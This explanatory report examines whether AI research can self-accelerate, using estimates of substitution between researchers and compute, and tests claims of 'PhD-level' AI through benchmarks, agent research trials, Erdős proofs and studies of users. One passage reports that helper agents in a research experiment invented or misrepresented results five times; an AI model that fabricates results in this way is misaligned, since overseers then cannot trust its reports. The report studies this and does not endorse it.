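Whitfill and Wu's second calculation counts experiments instead of raw computing power. As the leading models grow, a realistic test of a new idea may have to grow with them, so they divided each company's research compute by the compute it used for training. By this measure, the cost of an experiment rose faster than the cost of a researcher. The estimate of σ is −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers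 are useless without extra experiments.

Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant in the second calculation, and they warn that the result "could be badly wrong". In the first calculation, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices another way, crossing the threshold that determines whether chips impose a cap.

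Other evidence is indirect. Compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude at AI companies without a shortage of either input halting progress, which is hard to reconcile with a very low σ. This argument is weaker if progress depends on the number of experiments near full size, because those have needed more compute as models have grown. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. This favours the second calculation. So does a 2025 analysis by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues. It estimates efficiency gains in pretraining at 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

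A company could settle much of this with a randomised experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and experiment compute. For example, one group of teams could work as usual, a second could get twice the researchers, a third twice the compute, and a fourth both. If doubling only the researchers brings most of the fourth group's gain, the two inputs are substitutes. If neither doubling does much alone but both together do, they are complements. To choose between Whitfill and Wu's two calculations, the company would also have to vary the size of the test models and see whether small tests still pick out the right ideas as its largest models grow. This trial would be expensive. AI agents could stand in for the extra staff at lower cost, and the cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more they would get done in each case.

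### The time a training run takes

Chips also limit the loop because training runs take time. In the worked case with r = 2, the fourth doubling takes 2.1 months, which is shorter than a three-month training run. Suppose that every doubling needs a new run of that length. The first three doublings still take 13 months in total, but each later one takes three months. After 20 months, when efficiency becomes infinite in the original model, the software is about 40 times as efficient as at the start.

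A company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If its software needs half the computation, it can train the old model in half the time instead of training a better one in the same time. Shorter runs help AI keep improving AI quickly, but they leave less of each gain for making models better. Davidson and Houlden included this trade-off in a version of their simulation and report that their main conclusion held.

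### The loop in 2026

All these calculations start from the point where AI does all the research. Before then, better software can raise research effort by more or less than the software itself improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better software raises research effort. It lets the same chips do more AI research, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The paper's model leaves out the limits imposed by experiments and training runs.

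Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop is while people still do much of the work. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is a product of three numbers:

r × (gain in capability from better software) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) > 1

For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates for each model from many benchmarks. They take r to be 1 because efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. For the second number, they looked at how the index rises with training compute and assumed that better software has the same effect as more compute. By this estimate, one extra point on the index takes roughly 15% more software efficiency. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each point increases research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example,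 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research 15% more productive.

The third number is the hardest to get. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff who answered a survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, about three-fifths of the 15% the loop needed. AI could still have made progress faster, but each improvement led to a smaller one, and the effect faded out. The paper concludes that the loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seemed to be getting stronger.

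The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. But if all the gain came in the last eight points, because earlier models were of little use for research, the fourfold figure would mean about 19% for each of those points, which is above the threshold. The result also depends heavily on r. Using the estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, with effort still tripling, r becomes 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7.5%, so the reported 9% would be enough.

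The paper also describes a way to estimate the third number that doesn't rely on self-reported productivity. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a factor for how much better a more capable AI researcher is. Older studies put that factor between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, running AI researchers would have to take up about half of all research spending before the loop could sustain itself, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would barely be enough. No company publishes this share. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but the announcement as Cunningham and colleagues quote it doesn't give the final level.

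Two of the paper's nine authors discussed an earlier version in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), where they called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". Their caution seems right, because plausible changes to the inputs change the result a lot. The result is reasonable evidence that the loop was not running far above the threshold in 2026, but much weaker evidence about how long it would stay below.

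The calculation also leaves out the chips and data that a company buys with its AI revenue. Cunningham and colleagues work out a wider version that includes these purchases. In that version the strengths of the different channels add up, so if the research loop supplied 0.6, the economic channels would need to supply more than 0.4 for progress to keep speeding up. The researchers expect the economic channels to be slower, and there is hardly any direct evidence on how much AI capability affects economic output, which the wider version depends on.

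AI could cross the threshold without improving quickly at everything. A system could become very good at research that makes training more efficient, where a computer can check the result, and improve far more slowly at work that is harder to grade. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term.

### What an outsider would need to know

In the basic model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), whether the loop of AI improving AI amplifies itself depends on a reproduction number, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. More productive researchers can speed up progress without changing whether the loop amplifies itself, so fast progress at one company doesn't settle the question. When companies learn from one another, the number for the whole industry can be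 above 1 even if it is below 1 at every company. An outsider would therefore need the quantities in the table for several companies, and some idea of how quickly discoveries spread between them.

| Quantity | What it decides | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency | The numerator of r | Estimates from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, with little data on training compute since 2024 |
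| Growth in research effort, weighted by spending | The denominator of r | Staff up two- to threefold a year and chips about 3.3-fold, but nothing on the cost of running AI researchers |
| Extra research effort per step in capability | The strength of the loop before full automation | Mostly staff surveys |
| Substitution between researchers and compute (σ) | Whether a fixed stock of chips caps the speed-up | Whitfill and Wu's 2.58 and roughly zero |
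| Time from an idea to a model that uses it | How fast the loop can go round | Rough lengths of training runs |
| Room left for better software | How long an acceleration could last | Davidson and Houlden's guesses, which span ten orders of magnitude |

Companies could fill in most of the first three rows from their own records. Cunningham and colleagues considered what companies could safely publish when they drew up their list of requests. They most want to know how fast efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

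## What "the reasoning power of many PhDs" would mean

When Sam Altman promised a "team of Ph.D.-level experts in your pocket", he was claiming that the model reasons as well as someone with a PhD, that it does so in every subject, and that, like a team, it can do more than one expert can. A program that matched a good chemist but knew nothing else would meet the first claim but not the second. A thousand copies of a program would not be much of a team if they all did the same work.

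A doctorate certifies that its holder has completed original research. Many doctoral students sit exams, usually early on, but the degree depends on a thesis that adds to knowledge in the field and satisfies other specialists. This usually takes years. The student has to find a question worth asking, decide what evidence would answer it and notice when an approach has failed. An examiner has already done most of this for an exam question by choosing it, making sure it has an answer and writing the answer down.

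### Exams for experts

The most commonly cited test of PhD-level ability is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A). Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions so that a search engine would be little help. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were working towards one, got 65% right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they could use the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. Guessing would give 25%.

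GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 GPQA questions that expert testers answered correctly and most testers from outside the field did not. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the benchmark came out. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% in independent tests listed on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, in line with the 96% OpenAI reports.

That page compares the scores with 65% for PhD experts, but the 65% comes from all 448 questions. The benchmark index LabIndex lists 81.3% for experts on Diamond alone. Questions were included in Diamond partly because experts got them right, so a new group of experts might well score lower. GPT-6 Astra scores well above both figures, so on questions of this kind it beats specialists in their own fields.

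Errors in the exam also make scores this high harder to interpret. LabIndex cites an estimate by Epoch AI that about 8% of the Diamond questions (16 of 198) may be invalid. GPT-6 Astra gets only about seven questions wrong. Even if all seven were invalid, it would have given the official answer to the other nine invalid questions, whereas guessing would match about four of the 16. Either fewer questions are invalid than estimated, or the model has learned some official answers from its training data, or the flawed questions still contain clues to the official answer. A rise from 96% to 98% would therefore be very weak evidence of better reasoning.

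Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions across academic subjects, probably has more errors. Its organisers kept questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, and a question with a wrong official answer easily passes that filter. FutureHouse, a research non-profit, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions.

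Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of research-level mathematics problems with definite answers. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The best model had solved about 5% of the original Tier 4 problems in July 2025. By September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 problems in the corrected set. The two sets differ, but the corrections can explain only a small part of a rise that large. The claim of PhD-level reasoning is well supported for questions that already have a known answer.

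### Research without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came much closer to testing what a doctorate certifies. They gave an AI agent, a model that can run programs and work on its own for long periods, the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not the findings. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer resembles the data it was built for. The agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference, which researchers who wrote the original papers then graded as if it were a normal submission.

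The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete papers. Of the 11 collaborators who predicted how the engineering would go, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The graders were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own. But they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

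The agents' research judgement was much worse than their engineering. They tested good hypotheses on small datasets, often artificial or hand-picked, and abandoned the hypotheses when the first results were disappointing. One agent set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours. The other tried several ways to detect changed data from inside the model, failed, and concluded that no such method exists, which its grader called "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws over about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

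Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and had already chosen their own way of answering the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, though, because the scores of 2 and 1 were so low. A second run of one question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, failed in much the same way, except that this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

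A more serious gap is that no person took the same test. The original authors had worked for months, and someone with a new PhD might also write a poor paper in six days. So the experiment shows that the agents fell short of the standard for conference papers, but not how they compare with a PhD given the same time. Both companies have since released stronger models.

A larger version of this experiment could support the claim of PhD-level reasoning. Graders would judge the agents' papers alongside papers by recent PhDs who had the same question and the same amount of time, without knowing which were which. If the graders accepted the agents' papers about as often as the PhDs' papers, the agents would be doing PhD-level research in that field. The experiment would need many papers, because reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed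 on about a quarter of the decisions.

### Open problems in mathematics

The results in mathematics are much more favourable to the level claim. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark of 68 conjectures from the many hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, selected the conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult. All 68 were unsolved in August 2026, and a person who solved any one could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

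GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) adds that further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, raised Astra's total to five. The running list in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows 17 solutions from all sources by October 29, many of them from a single OpenAI release.

In that release, on October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. The claims include progress on some of the best-known problems in mathematics. Checking is far from complete. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct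 or fixable but also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because a sign error in one also undermined the other two. It revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company said it found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae, citing Scientific American, says outside experts spotted the error. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says he looked through 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

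A Lean proof removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and decide whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Lean also can't detect borrowed ideas. After OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had only found existing papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

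Success rates are also hard to establish. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 gives about 9%, but a family isn't a problem, and OpenAI published only results it considered significant. The Erdős benchmark's 3% is more informative because the benchmark has a known list of problems and a fixed budget, though it may understate mathematical ability. An OpenAI model's disproof of one famous Erdős conjecture was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical prose, and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long.

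First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, avoids that burden by using human referees. Mathematicians contributed ten problems they had solved but never published, and thirty experts judged the answers without knowing who or what had written them. At least one of four AI systems got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

So AI has produced mathematics that would count as original research if a person had done it. This is compatible with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found. A conjecture states exactly what has to be proved, and a correct proof settles it. But a researcher studying AI personas has to choose the data, the measurements and the standard of success, and the agents made most of their serious mistakes in those choices. The models also differed, so the difference in subject may not fully explain the difference in results.

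Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of its own problems, because the questions are so specialised. If so, the model also did part of the work of choosing what to study. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. Writing like the model's would still be a problem for a doctoral candidate. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls a senior colleague saying that if he had received one manuscript as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

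### Expertise in every field

Models already exceed any single person in breadth of knowledge. Highly skilled people who answered GPQA questions outside their own field scored only nine percentage points above guessing, even with full web access. GPT-6 Astra scores 96% across biology, physics and chemistry combined.

Altman's phrase, however, was "anything, any area you need", which covers far more than three sciences. *SuperGPQA* (2025) tests models across 285 graduate disciplines, but a model can have a good average on such a test and still do badly in individual fields. A model that averages 90% could have scored 94.5% in 265 disciplines and only 30% in the other 20. It would be a poor adviser in those 20, so the lowest scores matter more for this claim than the average.

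The evidence on research is much narrower than the evidence on exams. Most of the impressive results come from mathematics, where the work needs no laboratory and a computer can often check the outcome. Even the Erdős set covers only part of mathematics. Bloom says it reflects his own interests as well as Erdős's, and seven of its problems concern a single topic, Sidon sets. A doctorate in cell biology usually requires experiments on living cells, and one in anthropology may require a year of fieldwork. A model that only reads and writes can help plan such work and analyse the results, but someone else has to carry out the experiments and fieldwork.

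The breadth claim would be well supported if blind graders accepted AI research about as often as human research in a wide range of fields, including those such as history and medicine where no program can check the result. The fields would have to be chosen in advance and all the results published, because otherwise a company could report only the fields where its model did well.

### Counting copies as workers

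Chan and colleagues' figure of 20 million AI researchers is the number of copies OpenAI could run. How many experts those copies are equivalent to depends on what they produce.

One way is to compare costs. Take a task that a specialist can do, and divide the specialist's cost by the cost of getting an equally good result from the model. The answer is the number of specialists' worth of work that the same money buys. Failed attempts make this harder than it sounds, because the user pays for them too, and somebody has to find out which attempts failed:

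cost per usable result = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose a task takes a specialist 40 hours at $100 an hour, or $4,000. Each attempt by the model costs $300, the limit Epoch AI set for each Erdős problem, based on the prices AI companies charge developers. The model succeeds in one attempt out of four, and a specialist needs five hours, or $500, to check each attempt. Apart from the $300, these numbers are invented.

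| What the calculation includes | Cost per usable result | Specialists' worth of work for the price of one |
|---|---|---|
| Only the attempt that succeeds | $300 | 13.3 |
| All attempts, with no checking | $1,200 | 3.3 |
| All attempts, each checked by a specialist | $3,200 | 1.25 |
| All attempts, with a program rejecting the failures and a specialist checking the success | $1,700 | 2.4 |

The same model at the same price is worth 13 specialists or barely more than one, depending on what the calculation includes. If a specialist checks every attempt, checking four attempts would cost $2,000 even if the model were free, so the model could never be worth more than two specialists. At a success rate of one in ten, the checks alone would cost $5,000 per successful result, which is more than it would cost to have the specialist do the task.

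Most of the money spent on the Erdős benchmark also went to failed attempts. GPT-6 Astra's two solutions in the official run cost $218 and $247, but the whole run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All of Epoch's attempts cost over $220,000 and solved five problems, at a cost of at least $44,000 each. These figures can't be compared with the cost of human solutions because nobody had solved these problems before.

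OpenAI has said that the average result in its October release took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time. That average probably leaves out the problems the model failed to solve. It also doesn't show how much costs vary. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing power for its attempt at a single problem, Navier–Stokes.

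The other way to count is to measure how much more gets done when a user adds copies. Suppose the specialist in the example spends the whole 40-hour week checking the model's work. The specialist can check eight attempts in that time, which yields two usable results a week on average, compared with one without AI. A ninth attempt adds nothing, because the specialist has no time to read it. If a program rejects the failures first, the specialist can check eight successes a week, which takes 32 attempts. Beyond that, more copies add nothing unless checking gets faster.

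The cost method misses this limit, because the price per result is the same for eight attempts as for 8,000. It also misses the loss from working in parallel, which λ measures in the growth model. The number claim would therefore be well supported if usable output rose roughly in proportion when teams with the same number of human checkers received ten, a hundred or a thousand copies.

### Copies that fail together

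The calculations above assume that attempts are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of success whether or not the others succeed. But copies of a model have the same weights and training, so they are likely to share its mistakes. Experts who trained in different places can share mistakes too, though probably fewer.

Epoch AI's repeated attempts at the Erdős problems fit this pattern. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt had had a 7% chance of success, the odds of solving a given problem six times out of six would have been less than one in a million, but the model did this with problem 74. It failed in all 172 attempts on 63 other problems. Some of this reflects how hard each problem is, for people as well as for models, and the data can't separate that from errors peculiar to the model. Either way, running the same model again often didn't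 help.

For numerical estimates, statistics gives an exact measure of the loss. Suppose that each copy is as accurate as a human expert, the experts' errors are independent, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The average of n copies is then as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent experts. If ρ is 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 experts and a hundred are worth 4.8. No number of copies is ever worth more than five.

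Majority votes have a similar limit. If five independent experts are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority is right 94% of the time. Suppose copies of a model are also each right 80% of the time, but all make the same mistake on 15% of the questions. Their majority can't be right more than 85% of the time, no matter how many copies vote.

A good check can recover some of this loss, especially one that doesn't depend on the model's own judgement. On problem 548 in the Erdős set, one of Astra's three attempts succeeded. A majority vote would have rejected the correct proof, but the Lean check identified it. With a check this reliable, only one copy has to be correct, so it helps to have the copies try different approaches. But a check can't help when every attempt fails, as happened on 63 of the problems.

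Where no such program exists, another AI can do the checking, but the results are less certain. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the agent in charge, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case. The AI reviewers were less consistent. One recommended accepting early drafts that the others criticised severely, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. The stricter reviewers never recommended acceptance, but since both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether they recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

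AI checkers can also find mistakes that human experts have missed. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker that searched published, peer-reviewed AI papers for objective errors and proposed correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. A fair comparison between AI and human teams therefore has to count errors in the human work too. To measure how much a checker adds, researchers could give it a mix of sound papers and papers with known errors, then count the errors it misses and the sound papers it rejects.

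## Whether the gain reaches every individual

GPT-6 Astra's 96% on expert science questions measures how well the model answers when a researcher gives it a complete question and already knows the answer. Altman's promise was about people with a phone, who have neither a complete question nor the answer.

Suppose a landlord refuses to return a deposit, and the tenant turns to a chatbot. She needs access to a model good enough for the problem. She has to ask the right question, which may mean mentioning a contract clause she doesn't know is important. She has to judge the answer, because it might describe another country's law. Then she has to act on it by sending the right letter before a deadline. A lawyer with the same chatbot would find asking and judging easy. The tenant could fail at any of the four steps and not recover her deposit, however well the model does on law exams.

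### Access and use

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, and over 100 million paying customers, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). That is about one person in seven worldwide, of whom roughly one in twelve pays. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) that the paying total includes seats that businesses buy for their staff. It puts weekly users at 400 million in February 2025, so the number tripled in under two years. Google and Meta have each claimed about a billion monthly users, but TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* warns against comparing monthly figures with weekly ones.

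Most ChatGPT users don't get the best model. In August 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free accounts and gave subscribers GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* describes the three versions of GPT-5.6 as roughly "good", "better" and "best", with Luna as the "good" one. The difference may be small for everyday questions. In OpenAI's own tests, Luna made about 62% fewer factual errors than the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant, and Sol about 68% fewer. Free users also got a button that makes Luna spend longer on hard problems.

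OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers what people do with ChatGPT, based on a sample of messages up to September 2026. It leaves out company accounts and the coding tool Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people are more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task. Outside work, they mostly ask for information. Countries that started with little use per person are gradually catching up, and people over 35 send a growing share of messages almost everywhere.

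A minority of ChatGPT conversations are about work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, classed 20.8% as work and 19.6% as coursework, which leaves about 60% for personal matters. It cites a 2025 estimate of 27% for work worldwide. Writing was the largest category of work conversation in all four countries, and also in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026). The Australian study, which drew on a public collection of chatbot logs called WildChat, classed 41% of non-work conversations as self-expression, compared with 11% in OpenAI's global data. This discrepancy suggests that the results depend heavily on whose conversations researchers can get.

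Much of this use, such as improving emails, probably draws on little expert reasoning. But shares of messages don't measure how much each message matters, and one question about a symptom could be worth more to someone than a year of edited emails.

The number of users is even weaker evidence of gains. The 1.2 billion includes people who get useful advice, people who lose money on bad advice and people who would have done equally well with a search engine, so the total would be the same whether the average gain were large, zero or negative. A subscription is somewhat better evidence, but it shows only that the buyer expects at least $20 a month of benefit, and many people would pay that to write emails faster.

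### Asking and judging

*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) distinguishes skill with a chatbot from knowledge of the subject. It notes that in studies where novices gain most from AI, the novices are new to the subject and may or may not be new to the tool. Practice with chatbots can teach a tenant to paste in her whole contract and ask what is missing, but it won't teach her housing law.

Someone who asks an AI a legal question needs legal knowledge most when judging the answer. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, use the term "judgement burden" for the expertise and effort a learner needs to tell usable AI output from unusable output. The burden grows as the quality of the output varies more, and it disappears for the user if someone else checks the output first. It is heaviest for weaker users because they have the least knowledge, time and confidence for checking.

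How much a person gains from a model can depend on how well they can spot its wrong answers. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A specialist rejects 20 answers, 16 of which are wrong, so 76 of the 80 she keeps are right, or 95%. A novice who can't tell right answers from wrong ones also rejects 20, but effectively at random. On average, he rejects 16 right answers and four wrong ones, so 64 of the 80 he keeps are right. That is 80%, the same as if he had accepted every answer.

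Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. The tenant can look up whether a law exists, and anyone can see whether a program runs. More accurate models also reduce the need to check, which is the best reason to expect novices to catch up. If a model were wrong once in 100 answers, a novice who believed everything would be right 99% of the time. But the model would have to be that accurate on questions as novices ask them, with important details missing. Earlier research on decision aids, cited by Dang and Nguyen, found that people check less as a tool becomes more reliable, so they are likely to miss the errors that remain. And a lot of advice, such as whether to lower a shop's prices, can't be judged right or wrong at the time.

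Dang and Nguyen studied what happens when an expert takes over the checking. For one half of a first-year economics course at a British university, students received AI-generated podcasts, question lists and study guides that a named tutor had checked. Marks in that half rose by 2.34 out of 50, compared with the other half and with the previous year's students. About three-quarters of the average gain came from the lowest-scoring fifth. The result fits their theory, but no group received the same materials unchecked, so extra study material of any kind might have helped weak students just as much. The study also wasn't randomised, and students may have moved revision time between the two halves.

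### Trials with people of different skill

The trial closest to the PhD claim compared people with more and less education. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, who were recruited in late 2025. Participants received a fictional email from their boss about a business problem, along with several sources of information, and had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

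The table gives average scores in standard deviations, a measure of spread, measured from the average of the less educated group without AI. If scores follow a bell curve, a score one standard deviation above a group's average is higher than about 84% of the scores in that group.

| Education | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less than half of a degree or similar course after school | 0 | 1.24 |
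| More than half | 0.55 | 1.38 |

AI closed about three-quarters of the gap between the groups, and less educated people with AI scored 0.69 higher than more educated people without it. The PhD claim predicts this pattern, but at a much higher level of expertise. The task took about 20 minutes and needed no specialist knowledge, and the researchers supplied all the information. This made it easier to question the AI and judge its replies than it is in most real problems, and nobody had to act on those replies.

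Participants then answered questions about the same business problem without AI. Among the less educated participants, those who had used the assistant did 0.17 standard deviations better than those who hadn't, but they again trailed the more educated AI users, this time by 0.20. The two sets of questions aren't strictly comparable, but most of the gain in the AI-assisted replies seems not to have carried over to work without AI. Participants who had relied heavily on the assistant did much better in the follow-up only if they had also worked hard on the task.

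If AI works as a tutor, students should know more even after they stop using it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group was allowed to use AI and had ChatGPT, running the 2024 model GPT-4o, already open on their screens, but only about 70% of them used AI. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, the group with access scored an average of 7.2 percentage points higher than the other students, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, the lead was 3.9 points.

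How the students used AI seems to have mattered. Those who had it write for them handed in better essays that day, but their advantage was gone when they wrote unaided a week later. Students who used it to explain things stayed ahead on the tests. But the students chose how to use it, so that lead may only reflect keener students asking for more explanations.

Other learning trials have mixed results. Dang and Nguyen describe one in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better at practice problems but worse in the exam, which they took without it. A version with safeguards largely avoided the harm to exam performance. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

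The best-known trials of AI at work used older systems, and their results are now useful mainly for showing who gained. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an assistant given to 5,172 customer-support agents. According to a summary by Cruces and colleagues, the agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 30% to 34%, while the most experienced barely changed. Developers had trained the assistant on successful agents' conversations, so it could pass their methods on to beginners.

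Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks the AI model could do well, consultants with AI finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced much better work. The initially weaker performers improved by about 43%, compared with 17% for the top half. But on a task beyond the model's competence, consultants with AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those without it, so even highly educated professionals didn't reliably notice when to stop trusting the model.

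Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI business mentor and measured their revenue and profits. On average there was no significant effect, but owners whose businesses had been doing well gained, and those whose businesses had been doing badly lost. The average alone would have hidden both effects. Dang and Nguyen add that both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which advice they chose to act on. The trouble was therefore in judging the advice and acting on it, and better-worded questions would have changed little.

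Dang and Nguyen use the judgement burden to explain why AI helped weak performers in some trials and harmed them in others. In their account, it helped when its output was reliably good or carried expertise they lacked, and harmed them when they had to choose among answers of uneven quality. This is plausible, but they formed the explanation knowing the results, so those results can't test it. The evidence from programming fits the explanation less well. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments with 4,867 developers in which the less experienced gained more, and an analysis of over 160,000 developers in which the gains went mainly to the experienced.

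### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which, unlike in these trials, beginners did skilled physical work over weeks. In summer 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled a demanding virology procedure. After everyone had taken a four-hour course in using AI, the researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to a group that had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

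The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is weak evidence against a benefit because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

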